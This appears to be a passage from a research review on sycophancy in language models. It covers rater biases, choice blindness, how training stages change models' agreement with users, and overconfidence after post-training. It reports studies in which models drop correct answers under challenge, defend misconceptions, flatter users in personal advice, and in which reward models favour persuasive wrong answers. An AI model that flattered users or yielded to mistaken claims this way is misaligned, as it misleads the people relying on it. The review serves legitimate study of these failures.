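The same 63% agreement could arise without any mistakes if a quarter of people preferred the other answer on every pair. Some disagreement does seem to reflect real differences in preference. Wu cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which raters' preferences diverged for systematic reasons on more than 30% of examples. Groups of experts may disagree too, according to *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation. Disagreement is stronger evidence of error when a question has one right answer. If two raters disagree on 37% of yes-or-no factual questions, one of them is wrong each time, so at least 18.5% of their labels are wrong.

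Raters also agree more about some qualities than others. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had Prolific workers mark specific kinds of error in model outputs, and collected five extra sets of marks for 200 pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the workers reached 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, which takes more work to check.

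### Agreeing with the user

Sharma and colleagues ran a regression on 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs to estimate how strongly raters prefer agreement. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on features such as truthfulness, and the regression used these comparisons to predict which answer the crowdworker chose. It was correct on 71.3% of pairs not used to fit it, about as often as Anthropic's reward model.

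No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. If two answers differed only in the strongest feature, the one that had it would therefore win about 56% of the time, a lead of 0.24 points in the Bradley–Terry model. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal. The preferences for truthful answers and for answers that match the user's views conflict only when the user is wrong, and ordinary conversations provide limited evidence about what raters do then.

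Sharma and colleagues tested that case. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from a benchmark and a podcast on health myths and the rest from GPT-4, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt they generated one paragraph that corrected the user and another that defended the misconception. Five crowdworkers per prompt chose between the two paragraphs without looking anything up, making 1,330 choices in all. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, assigned to the claim being true.

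The reward model used to train Claude 2, which was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness, showed a similar pattern. It usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it favoured the sycophantic paragraph 45% of the time. This preference depended partly on what the user asked for. When the researchers added an exchange in which the user requested the truth, and then used the reward model to select among many answers, the selected answers were less sycophantic. The reward model could therefore distinguish true from false better than its ordinary scores suggested.

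A model instructed to deceive wrote the defending paragraphs, and the researchers kept the best of 4,096 attempts by reward score. This made the test harder for raters, because the paragraphs were far more persuasive than a typical wrong answer. The test was easier in another way, because the crowdworkers had not written the prompts and had no stake in the belief. Some of the hardest items are also debatable, such as the claim that human diets are worse than they used to be because of processed and junk food, so a rater who preferred the defending paragraph there was not clearly mistaken.

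Claude 2, however, gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true. When a crowdworker chose the paragraph defending one of these, the label contradicted a correct judgment by the model. Claude 2 had already been trained on human feedback, so this doesn't show that a base model would have judged as accurately.

### Assertive answers and hidden mistakes

Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered raters' overall opinion of an output more than any other kind of error, while factual errors and misreadings of the material in the prompt lowered it much less. They collected 900 outputs, written by four language models or by people, that summarized news articles, described products or explained how to do something. One set of workers marked ten kinds of error in the outputs, and a different set rated their overall quality from 1 to 5. Four kinds of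 error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect on the ratings, but each occurred in under 1% of outputs, so the experiment can't show how raters would react to them.

The workers who marked errors also let their general impression of an answer influence their factual judgments. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request.

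In a second experiment, with 1,500 outputs, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. They then labelled 300 examples themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. Workers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. Workers found more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without an instruction about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. The researchers suggest that the cautious answers were shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

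This is good evidence of a systematic error, since an assertive tone misleads workers in the same direction. But it rests on the researchers' own labels, and they acknowledge that their judgments are not strictly unbiased. The comparison also leaves out refusals, which the instruction to be cautious raised from 3.5% to 24% of outputs.

Raters also gave higher quality ratings to more assertive answers (a correlation of 0.68) and to answers in more complex language (0.53). Either preference could be partly justified. The researchers checked the facts themselves and found fewer errors in the more complex answers, so a rater who used complexity as a rough sign of accuracy would have been right more often than not in this sample.

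### Length and style

Raters' preference for long answers may also be partly justified, since a longer answer can explain more. In the misconception test, Sharma and colleagues compared the sycophantic paragraphs with one-line denials such as "I don't think that's right." The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic paragraph higher 95% of the time. This was probably mostly a preference for explanation over unexplained denial, because the same model usually scored the correction higher when it included reasons.

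People can also like a wrong answer for its style. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute this preference to the wordy, conversational style of ChatGPT's answers.

A reward model may favour longer answers even if the raters do not. When Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF, longer answers received slightly higher scores, with a correlation of 0.16. When Wu reversed a random 30% of the training labels, the correlation rose to 0.29. With 50% reversed, the labels carried no information about what raters preferred, but the model's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length. That preference must have come from the network or the training procedure, and accurate labels seem to have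 reduced it. Researchers who find that a reward model favours long answers therefore need to check the raters' choices before attributing the preference to them.

### Choices that raters do not recognize

Wu's main experiment tested whether people notice when someone misreports their choice. After a participant chose an answer, a new page showed it and asked for the reasons. For four of each participant's 20 pairs, the page instead showed the rejected answer and described it as the participant's choice. Participants pointed out the switch in 18 of 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 participants never did. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found a similar detection rate when researchers switched photographs of faces.

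In one case, a user had asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The next page showed a different answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Some participants who did not object to the switch still had a real preference for the answer they had originally chosen. In 69 of the 200 cases, about a third, they never mentioned the switch but gave reasons that fitted their original choice and not the answer on the page. In 42 cases they defended the switched answer on its own content, and in 71 their reasons were too vague to tell. AI models sorted the cases, with manual checks.

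Wu concludes that raters partly construct their preferences as they are asked for them. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because a dataset records the rater's first choice, and nobody switches that choice in normal annotation work. The experiment does not measure how often raters would choose differently if they saw the same pair again, which Wu leaves to future work. The page with the switched answer also hid the other answer, while professional annotation tools often keep both in view.

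To see how much unstable labels would matter, Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on data with some labels reversed at random. Reversing about 16% of labels halved the smaller model's average score gap between chosen and rejected answers, and reversing 33% halved the larger model's. Accuracy fell much more slowly, so a developer who watches only accuracy could easily miss the damage. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on the original test comparisons was only 4.5 points lower. These results fit the theory of random error, in which wrong labels shrink a preference long before they reverse it.

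Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly erased what both models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. Wu argues that real instability would also concentrate on close pairs, but the evidence comes from AI judges, not from the 50 participants. Wu's procedure also reversed every label on the close pairs, a systematic error that does more damage than an unsure rater choosing more or less at random.

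### Haste, fatigue and help from chatbots

Limited time and effort could explain some of these mistakes, particularly the missed factual errors. Hosking and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both raise this possibility, but they cite research on other kinds of online work. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Ipeirotis and colleagues for the claim that annotators look for shortcuts, and Sharma and colleagues cite Chmielewski and Kucker's study of the quality of survey data from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Neither group varied how long raters worked or how much time they had for each answer. Hosking and colleagues did show raters only two outputs at a time, because they expected that showing five would make them less attentive.

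A rater could also ask a chatbot which answer to choose. Wu disabled copying and pasting, which makes it harder to submit a chatbot's explanation, but a rater could still follow its advice. The dataset would then record an AI label as a human one, including any bias the AI has. Wu's tests suggest that such labels can be easy to sway. After 13 AI models had each chosen between pairs of answers, Wu told them, without giving a reason, that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider. The median model switched its choice 91% of the time.

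### Flattery in personal advice

When someone asks for advice about a quarrel, there is often no fact to check the answer against, and a supportive answer may be what the person wants. Researchers use the term social sycophancy for excessive affirmation of users themselves, including their actions, perspective and self-image. A model can be sycophantic in this way while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who admits to a mistake that they did nothing wrong.

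*ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour, also uses its measures to compare preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation. This suggests that the human raters favoured gentler wording more than agreement, and gentle wording is not in itself an error of judgment. Of the requests, 99 came from UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4 rather than people.

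Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how people respond to answers that take their side. In the first experiment, 804 people each read one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's top comment had blamed the writer, but GPT-4o had not. Participants imagined being the writer and read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a version rewritten in a similar style to blame them. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict of their own over eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

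The table gives the average rating from people who received supportive replies, relative to the average from those who received critical ones.

| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the model's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the model's morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
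| Feeling of having been right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

In the first experiment, people gave higher quality ratings to advice that contradicted the forum's verdict, and the same advice made them more confident that they had been right. They also didn't seem to recognize it as flattery, since they described the supportive model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In the published version, which has the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people. They told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. In both groups, supportive replies made people feel more strongly that they had been right and less willing to make amends, and the stated source didn't significantly change either effect.

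The design limits what the results can show about how ratings affect a model. Each participant saw only one kind of reply. A rater who compares a supportive answer with a critical one might notice what the supportive answer leaves out, and choose differently. In the second experiment, the alternative was a model told to treat the participant's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so part of the gap in quality ratings may reflect dislike of unfair criticism. That experiment also had no independent judgment of who was at fault. Some participants may have behaved well, in which case the supportive model was right and deserved its higher rating.

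Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement most strongly when they rate answers to their own prompts. The two experiments do not support this, since the quality gap was 9% both for imagined disputes and for participants' own. However, the experiments differ in too many other ways to test the conjecture, because participants with their own conflicts also chose what to say and could argue back.

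### From biased ratings to a changed model

Biased ratings can push a model toward worse judgments, but its judgment can still improve. Sharma and colleagues saw both outcomes when they optimized answers against the Claude 2 reward model. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the selected answers were less likely to give in to a user's mistaken suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to adjust its praise of a text to the user's opinion of it. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

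Ratings can also improve answers less than they should. In another test, Sharma and colleagues took 4,096 answers to each misconception from a model told to be sycophantic, and had the reward model choose among them. This made the answers more truthful overall. On the hardest misconceptions, though, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer if there was one. A developer who compared the results only with the starting model would call this a correction and miss how much the bias had limited it.

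Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2's answers were more assertive. The researchers, two of whom (out of three) worked at Cohere, call this result preliminary because the models differ in many other ways. Still, it shows that a less assertive answer can earn a high rating.

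Cheng and colleagues think that training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. They found that 11 widely used models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 forum posts whose writers the community had blamed, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. Because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, any disagreement with the community counted as taking the writer's side, even if a model was just as likely to blame writers whom the community had cleared. The researchers also had no versions of these models from before training on human feedback to compare them with.

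Base models are hard to compare with their post-trained versions on open-ended advice. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) ran the *ELEPHANT* benchmark on successive checkpoints from three training pipelines and used an AI judge to check whether each reply was coherent and addressed the user's situation. Only 15–48% of the base models' replies passed, compared with more than 90% for most post-trained versions. A difference in sycophancy between a base model and its post-trained version can therefore reflect the base model's trouble producing usable replies as well as any change in judgment.

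## Agreement with the user, measured at each stage of training

Raters tend to favour answers that match the user's views, and training on their choices can make a model agree with users more often. Some developers publish checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from each stage of training, so researchers can look for when a model starts to abandon correct answers that a user disputes.

### Early results from base models

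Perez and colleagues (2022) tested models with prompts in which a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large pretrained models already sided with the user, and RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it.

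*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that sycophancy in PaLM, a base model from Google, grew with model size and increased further with instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, rejected false statements about simple addition when asked neutrally but accepted the same statements when the user claimed to believe them. Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on generated examples that contained no mathematics. All but the smallest version regained nearly perfect accuracy whatever the user claimed, so the earlier training had not erased what the model knew about addition.

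In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist put the Perez questions about language research to OpenAI's models and reached a different conclusion. Yao and colleagues report that the base models showed little or no sycophancy, and only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

More recent open models fall between these results. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, three base models took the user's side on 71–72% of the Perez questions, where 50% would be neutral. Their finished versions did so on 92–94%. In one of them, OLMo 3, the largest increase came after preference training, in a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

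Yao and colleagues used factual questions because questions of opinion have no agreed right answer, and without one they couldn't tell whether a model had abandoned a better answer.

### How far a claim moves an answer

A model changes its answer only if the user's claim has more influence than the model's original preference. Yao and colleagues measure the two separately. Take a question with four options, where C is right and the user writes "I think the answer is B". With invented probabilities, suppose the model gives C 70% and B 10% before it sees the claim. C then has a lead, measured in log-odds, of

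$$\text{gap}_0 = \ln\frac{0.70}{0.10} \approx 1.95$$

With the claim in the prompt, suppose C falls to 40% and B rises to 50%. The lead is now ln(0.40/0.50), or about −0.22, and the model answers B. The push is the lead that the claim took away:

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_{\text{claim}} \approx 1.95 + 0.22 = 2.17$$

A firmer model might start with C at 96% and B at 1%, a lead of 4.56. The same push reduces the lead to 2.39, so C is still about eleven times as likely as B and the answer doesn't change. Someone who counted only changed answers would call the second model less sycophantic, although the claim influenced both models equally.

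Yao and colleagues applied this measure to 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each a base model and the versions trained from it. The lineages were OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3 (which starts from the Llama-3.1 base), Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Each question appeared once without a claim and then with each of 40 claims about the answer, which named the right answer in one version and a wrong answer in another. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters directly and checked that the models wrote the same letter when they answered freely.

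Post-training increased the typical lead of a model's first-choice answer over its second by a factor of two to twenty, but changed accuracy on MMLU by at most three percentage points. When the prompt contained a user's wrong claim, it shifted the post-trained models toward the wrong answer at least as much as it shifted their base models, but was less often enough to overcome their larger leads and make them switch. The larger leads also make it harder for a user to correct a model that is wrong.

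### Claims in the prompt

The base models already gave different weight to different speakers. Yao and colleagues ranked the sentences by how strongly each one pushed a model towards a wrong answer. From this ranking they chose ten comparisons, such as whether "I insist" pushes harder than "I think the answer might be", and whether a professor's claim pushes harder than one from a stranger who is almost always wrong. Across five lineages and four datasets, the direction of the difference was the same in the base model and its released version in 196 of 200 cases.

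This is good evidence that deference to claims in a prompt begins in pretraining, though the match is closest for large differences, and post-training reordered some sentences in the middle of the ranking. Three of the ten comparisons also tested only whether an actual claim has a larger effect than the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which makes no claim about the answer. That sentence alone had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement, so part of what looks like deference is a tendency to repeat a letter that has just appeared.

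Compared with this bare mention, a professor's or user's opinion added about one point to the log-odds of the wrong answer in the base models, multiplying the odds by about 2.7. After post-training, it added two to four points in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but about the same as before in the Llama-3.1 lineage. Some of the changes were improvements. The base models gave the unreliable stranger's claim about as much weight as a bare mention, and the post-trained versions gave it slightly less.

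Yao and colleagues repeated these tests on MMLU with larger models, Llama-3.1 at 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at up to 72 billion. A user's claim swayed the larger models about as much as the smaller ones, and a 70-billion-parameter base model still held its answers less firmly than an 8-billion-parameter post-trained one. The professor's claim gained influence relative to the user's as model size increased, in both base and post-trained models.

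### Objections after the model has answered

Post-training had a different effect when the user disputed an answer the model had already given. Yao and colleagues let each model answer, then replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. They counted how often a model dropped a correct answer. In another version, the user replied "I think the answer is B", where B was a wrong option.

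To compare models at equal certainty, they divided each model's right answers into five groups by the size of the original lead and plotted each group at its median lead. The table shows the MMLU results for the groups with the smallest and largest leads.

| | Bare objection, least firm fifth | Bare objection, firmest fifth | Wrong option named, firmest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 20% or less, but more for Qwen2.5 | Near zero | Zero for Mistral, about half for Llama-3.1 |
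| Released versions | Over 50%, and nearly all for Llama-3.1 | 6–52% | All for OLMo-2, nearly all for Llama-3.1 and Mistral, about a quarter for Qwen2.5 |

The base row covers only three models, because the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. Post-trained models usually have larger leads, so even the fifth of a base model's answers with the largest leads may have leads no larger than those in the middle of its post-trained version's range. But when compared at equal leads, every post-trained checkpoint still dropped correct answers after the bare objection more often than its base model did.

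When the user objected without naming another option, every post-trained model dropped its most certain answers less often than its least certain ones. Certainty offered little protection when the user named a wrong option. Post-trained models accepted the wrong option on 12–52% of questions when the user included it with the question, and on 61–100% when the user gave it in reply to the model's answer.

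Qwen2.5 Instruct, the released version of Qwen2.5, was the exception. It switched to the user's view on nearly all of the answers it held least firmly, but on only about a quarter of those it held most firmly. On the firmest answers, it resisted the user more than its base model did. Post-training therefore doesn't necessarily make a model give in regardless of how sure it is. Yao and colleagues can't tell which part of Qwen's training caused the difference.

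A model is sometimes right to give way. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user disputes 8 of the right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. A disputed answer then has a 60% chance of being wrong, so the model should take the objection seriously. The test counts only answers that were initially right, so it measures the harm of giving way but not the benefit. It is still fair to criticize OLMo-2 for abandoning its firmest answers as readily as its weakest when the user named an alternative, because an objection should count for less when the model has better grounds for its answer.

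The setting is also narrow, since each conversation had only two turns and the models gave a single letter without reasoning first. A model that reasons first might defend its answer better, or it might find reasons to agree with the user. Yao and colleagues tested larger models only on claims in the prompt, so the results on objections apply only to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Base models that rarely follow a cue

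Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found almost no deference in most base models, even to claims in the prompt. They added seven kinds of misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggested answer, irrelevant facts, sample questions with wrong answers, and a fabricated earlier reply from the assistant. A model "flipped" if it was right without the cue but chose the cue's answer with it, and "resisted" if it was right both times. The table gives flips as a share of flips and resistances combined, calculated from the paper's counts.

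| Model family | All cues, base | All cues, post-trained | User's suggestion, base | User's suggestion, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 47% | 0.5% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.6% | 32% | 1.8% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 50% | 8.4% | 37% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7.6% | 65% | 7.2% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 24% | 25% | 13% |

Except for Qwen2.5, this is the opposite of what Yao and colleagues found. Their base models followed a claim in the prompt more often than the post-trained versions did. Yao and colleagues suggest that the two studies are compatible because Gupta and colleagues count changed answers and do not measure push. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also disagree about which models change their answers more often.

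The prompts probably account for much of the difference. Gupta and colleagues gave base and post-trained models identical prompts, and the base models seem to have handled them badly. On MMLU questions with a user's suggestion, the Llama-3.1 base model flipped or resisted on only 159 questions, while the post-trained version did so on 971. But when Yao and colleagues asked MMLU questions in a plainer format, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 64% and 67%. A base model that answered every question with the same letter would also get few right and almost never flip. The published counts don't show whether this happened, but they suggest that the prompts failed to elicit what the base model could do. The low flip rates are therefore weak evidence that base models can resist a user.

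Gupta and colleagues also tested whether a base model's internal activity could separate the questions on which its post-trained version flipped from those on which it resisted. Given a random question of each kind, a simple probe correctly identified the one that flipped 70% of the time when the prompt included a user's suggestion, compared with 54% when the researchers removed it. The other cues made little difference. A user's suggestion therefore affects a base model's internal activity even when it does not change the model's answer, which agrees with Yao and colleagues' findings.

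Among the four released OLMo-2 checkpoints, the largest change came after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The share of initially correct answers that flipped rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, before any preference training. The internal pattern that distinguished answers that flipped from those that held was also nearly as clear after SFT as in the final model.

Base models can also look worse than the models trained from them when the user argues back. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested models on mathematical and medical questions, with rebuttals that became more elaborate and eventually cited sources. The three base models abandoned 59–78% of their correct answers, more than any later checkpoint in the same families. These rebuttals offered supposed evidence, and a separate AI model judged the free-form answers. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection with no evidence,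 and their test needed no judge. The rebuttal test also didn't adjust for how firmly each model held its answers. Evidence and firmness don't explain every conflicting result, though. Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with 3–4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers under a bare challenge.

### What preference training changed

Results for Tülu-3 complicate the case against preference training. In Yao and colleagues' test, the SFT checkpoint gave in to the bare objection more often than any other version of Tülu-3, at every level of certainty, and DPO then reduced this. Two other groups also found a decrease with their own tests. But in OLMo-2, giving in became more common at every stage from SFT to the final model.

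The clearest evidence that agreement with the user rises during preference training comes from OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The table compares these results with those from *Don't Blame The Preferences*, which also tested the base models.

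| Model and test | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3, rebuttals on facts | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Tülu-3, agreement with opinions | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| OLMo 3, rebuttals on facts | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| OLMo 3, challenges by Blank and colleagues | not tested | 12% | 32% | little changed |
| OLMo 3, agreement with opinions | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |

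In Tülu-3, the same preference training made the model better at keeping factual answers and more likely to adopt users' opinions. A developer who tested only one of these behaviors could draw the wrong conclusion about the other. The results for OLMo 3 differ in size because the SFT model already gave up its answers to most questions when it received rebuttals, so that rate had less room to rise than the rate under short challenges.

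*Don't Blame The Preferences* compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with preference training across three tests and three model families, including SmolLM3. Sycophancy scores rose during preference training in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase in sycophantic personal advice came during SFT. The researchers also estimated how strongly the training data expressed sycophancy, using a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers. SFT and preference data had similar average scores on this measure, but the models saw 7 to 43 times more SFT examples, so the researchers conclude that SFT exposes models to more sycophancy.

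However, the amount of exposure is a poor measure of what a model learns from DPO, because DPO trains it on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. Blank and colleagues tested this by training the OLMo 3 SFT model to imitate only the chosen answers. Sycophancy rose less than half as much as under DPO. Six other methods that contrast chosen and rejected answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO.

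### The source of the preference data

The increase in OLMo 3 did not require anyone to reward agreement. About half of its preference pairs came from a simple rule that marked the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as chosen and the answer from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected. The large model was 22.5 times more likely than the small one to abandon a right answer when challenged. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the model gave in 35% of the time. When they reversed the labels, it gave in 0.6% of the time, compared with 12% for the SFT model they started from. The prompts and answers were the same in both runs, so the labels caused the difference.

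Blank and colleagues then trained 15 more models on answers from different pairs of teacher models, one writing the chosen answers and the other the rejected ones. The larger the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates, the more sycophantic the trained model usually became. The ratio accounted for about three-quarters of the variation between the models. They also ran a similar experiment with Tülu-3. DPO on the original data had slightly reduced its sycophancy, but sycophancy more than doubled when they replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models.

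The problem was almost invisible in the individual answers. Only 11 conversations in the whole OLMo 3 preference dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none contained the behaviour the trained model showed. An AI judge found that 5.9% of the chosen answers agreed with the user's stance, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time. If agreeing answers gain because they score higher, as Shapira and colleagues propose, these comparisons should have made the model less sycophantic. Blank and colleagues think the model instead learned from slight differences spread across many ordinary answers. Removing the 60,000 examples most closely associated with the behaviour did not reduce it.

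These experiments provide little evidence about human raters, because AI systems supplied the preference labels for both OLMo 3 and Tülu-3. For OLMo 3, some labels came from the rule about model size and others from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For Tülu-3, a GPT model judged answers from a pool of models. Human raters' preference for flattery therefore can't explain the increase in OLMo 3, and the decrease in Tülu-3 doesn't show that human ratings are harmless. Yao and colleagues do not separate human from AI labels in their other lineages, so their comparisons can't isolate the effect of human raters either. A person who consistently preferred a stronger model's answers for their quality might pass on its sycophancy in the same way, but Blank and colleagues did not test human labels.

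Human ratings may also have influenced the earlier stages. *Don't Blame The Preferences* points out that much of the SFT data came from leading AI models that had already gone through preference training. A model that imitates their answers could learn to agree with users without any rater judging its own output. In a preliminary check, the paper found less sycophancy in a Stanford dataset of human preferences than in either the SFT or the preference data. But the check did not cover the private ratings used to train the models that wrote the SFT answers.

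Human ratings may influence even a base model. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen2.5's developers used earlier post-trained Qwen models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. This might explain why the Qwen2.5 base model followed cues so readily, though their comparison can't test that explanation. If it is correct, we can't use this base model to see how a model judges before human ratings have influenced it.

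## Confidence and persuasive error before and after feedback

Yao and colleagues found that post-training makes a model favour its top answer much more strongly but barely changes how often that answer is right. This overconfidence can do harm even if no answer changes, because people use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check. The harm is greater if the model also learns to make its wrong answers more convincing.

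### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into $B$ groups by confidence, often ten, and find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group $S_b$. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

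$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(S_b) - \text{conf}(S_b)\big|$$

Take an invented model that answers the same 100 questions before and after post-training and gets 68 right each time.

| Confidence | Questions before | Right before | Questions after | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 0 | – |
| 75% | 40 | 28 | 10 | 5 |
| 95% | 20 | 18 | 90 | 63 |

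Before post-training, the gaps are 0, 5 and 5 percentage points, which gives an ECE of 3 points. Afterwards, both remaining groups have a gap of 25 points, so the ECE rises to 25 points, even though the model is right as often as before.

A model that reported 68% confidence in every answer here would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone find its mistakes. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. At an AUC of 0.5, confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones. In the example, the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.54.

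A model's confidence can mean either the probability it assigns to its answer or the number it writes when asked how sure it is. Post-training can affect the two differently.

### Base models and their released versions

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites two early reports, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), as evidence that models trained with RLHF tend to be overconfident, possibly because training concentrates their probability on fewer answers. A chart in OpenAI's report shows that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training than before.

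More recent measurements on open models show the same change. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 base models with their released versions on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult academic questions. ECE was 2–7 points for the base models and 33–66 points for the released versions. Accuracy rose for some models and fell for others, by three points at most. On GPQA, another difficult test, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

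Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, measured answer probabilities and stated confidence in Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama-3.1 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used three sets of multiple-choice questions, which gave nine comparisons. After post-training, answer probabilities were worse calibrated in all nine, while stated confidence was better calibrated in six.

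Some of those six improvements came from a model moving from too little confidence to too much. On easy science questions, the Llama base model reported 49% confidence on average and was right 82% of the time. Its post-trained version was right equally often and reported 90% confidence, which is closer to its accuracy. On the harder MMLU questions, the same change made calibration worse because stated confidence rose from 48% to 92% while accuracy rose only from 64% to 68%. The base model reported nearly the same confidence on both tests, although its accuracy was 18 points lower on MMLU. It may have been bad at estimating its own accuracy, or the prompt may have failed to elicit a better estimate.

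Calibration doesn't always get worse. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well models sort requests by what the user wants. Of eight released models, five were less well calibrated than their base models and three were better calibrated. The released Qwen2.5-7B had about half the ECE of its base model, but Hu and colleagues and Proskurina and colleagues both found the opposite for the same pair on exam questions. The intent study used only an approximate measure of confidence. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) also got mixed results at first, but found consistent harm under stricter analysis conditions.

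### Reward models that prefer stated confidence

Leng and colleagues isolated the effect of preference training by comparing preference-trained models with SFT models rather than base models. They prompted two pairs of public models to rate, from 0 to 10, their confidence in answers to commonsense questions. The preference-trained models' ratings clustered near the top of the scale, while the SFT models' ratings varied more widely.

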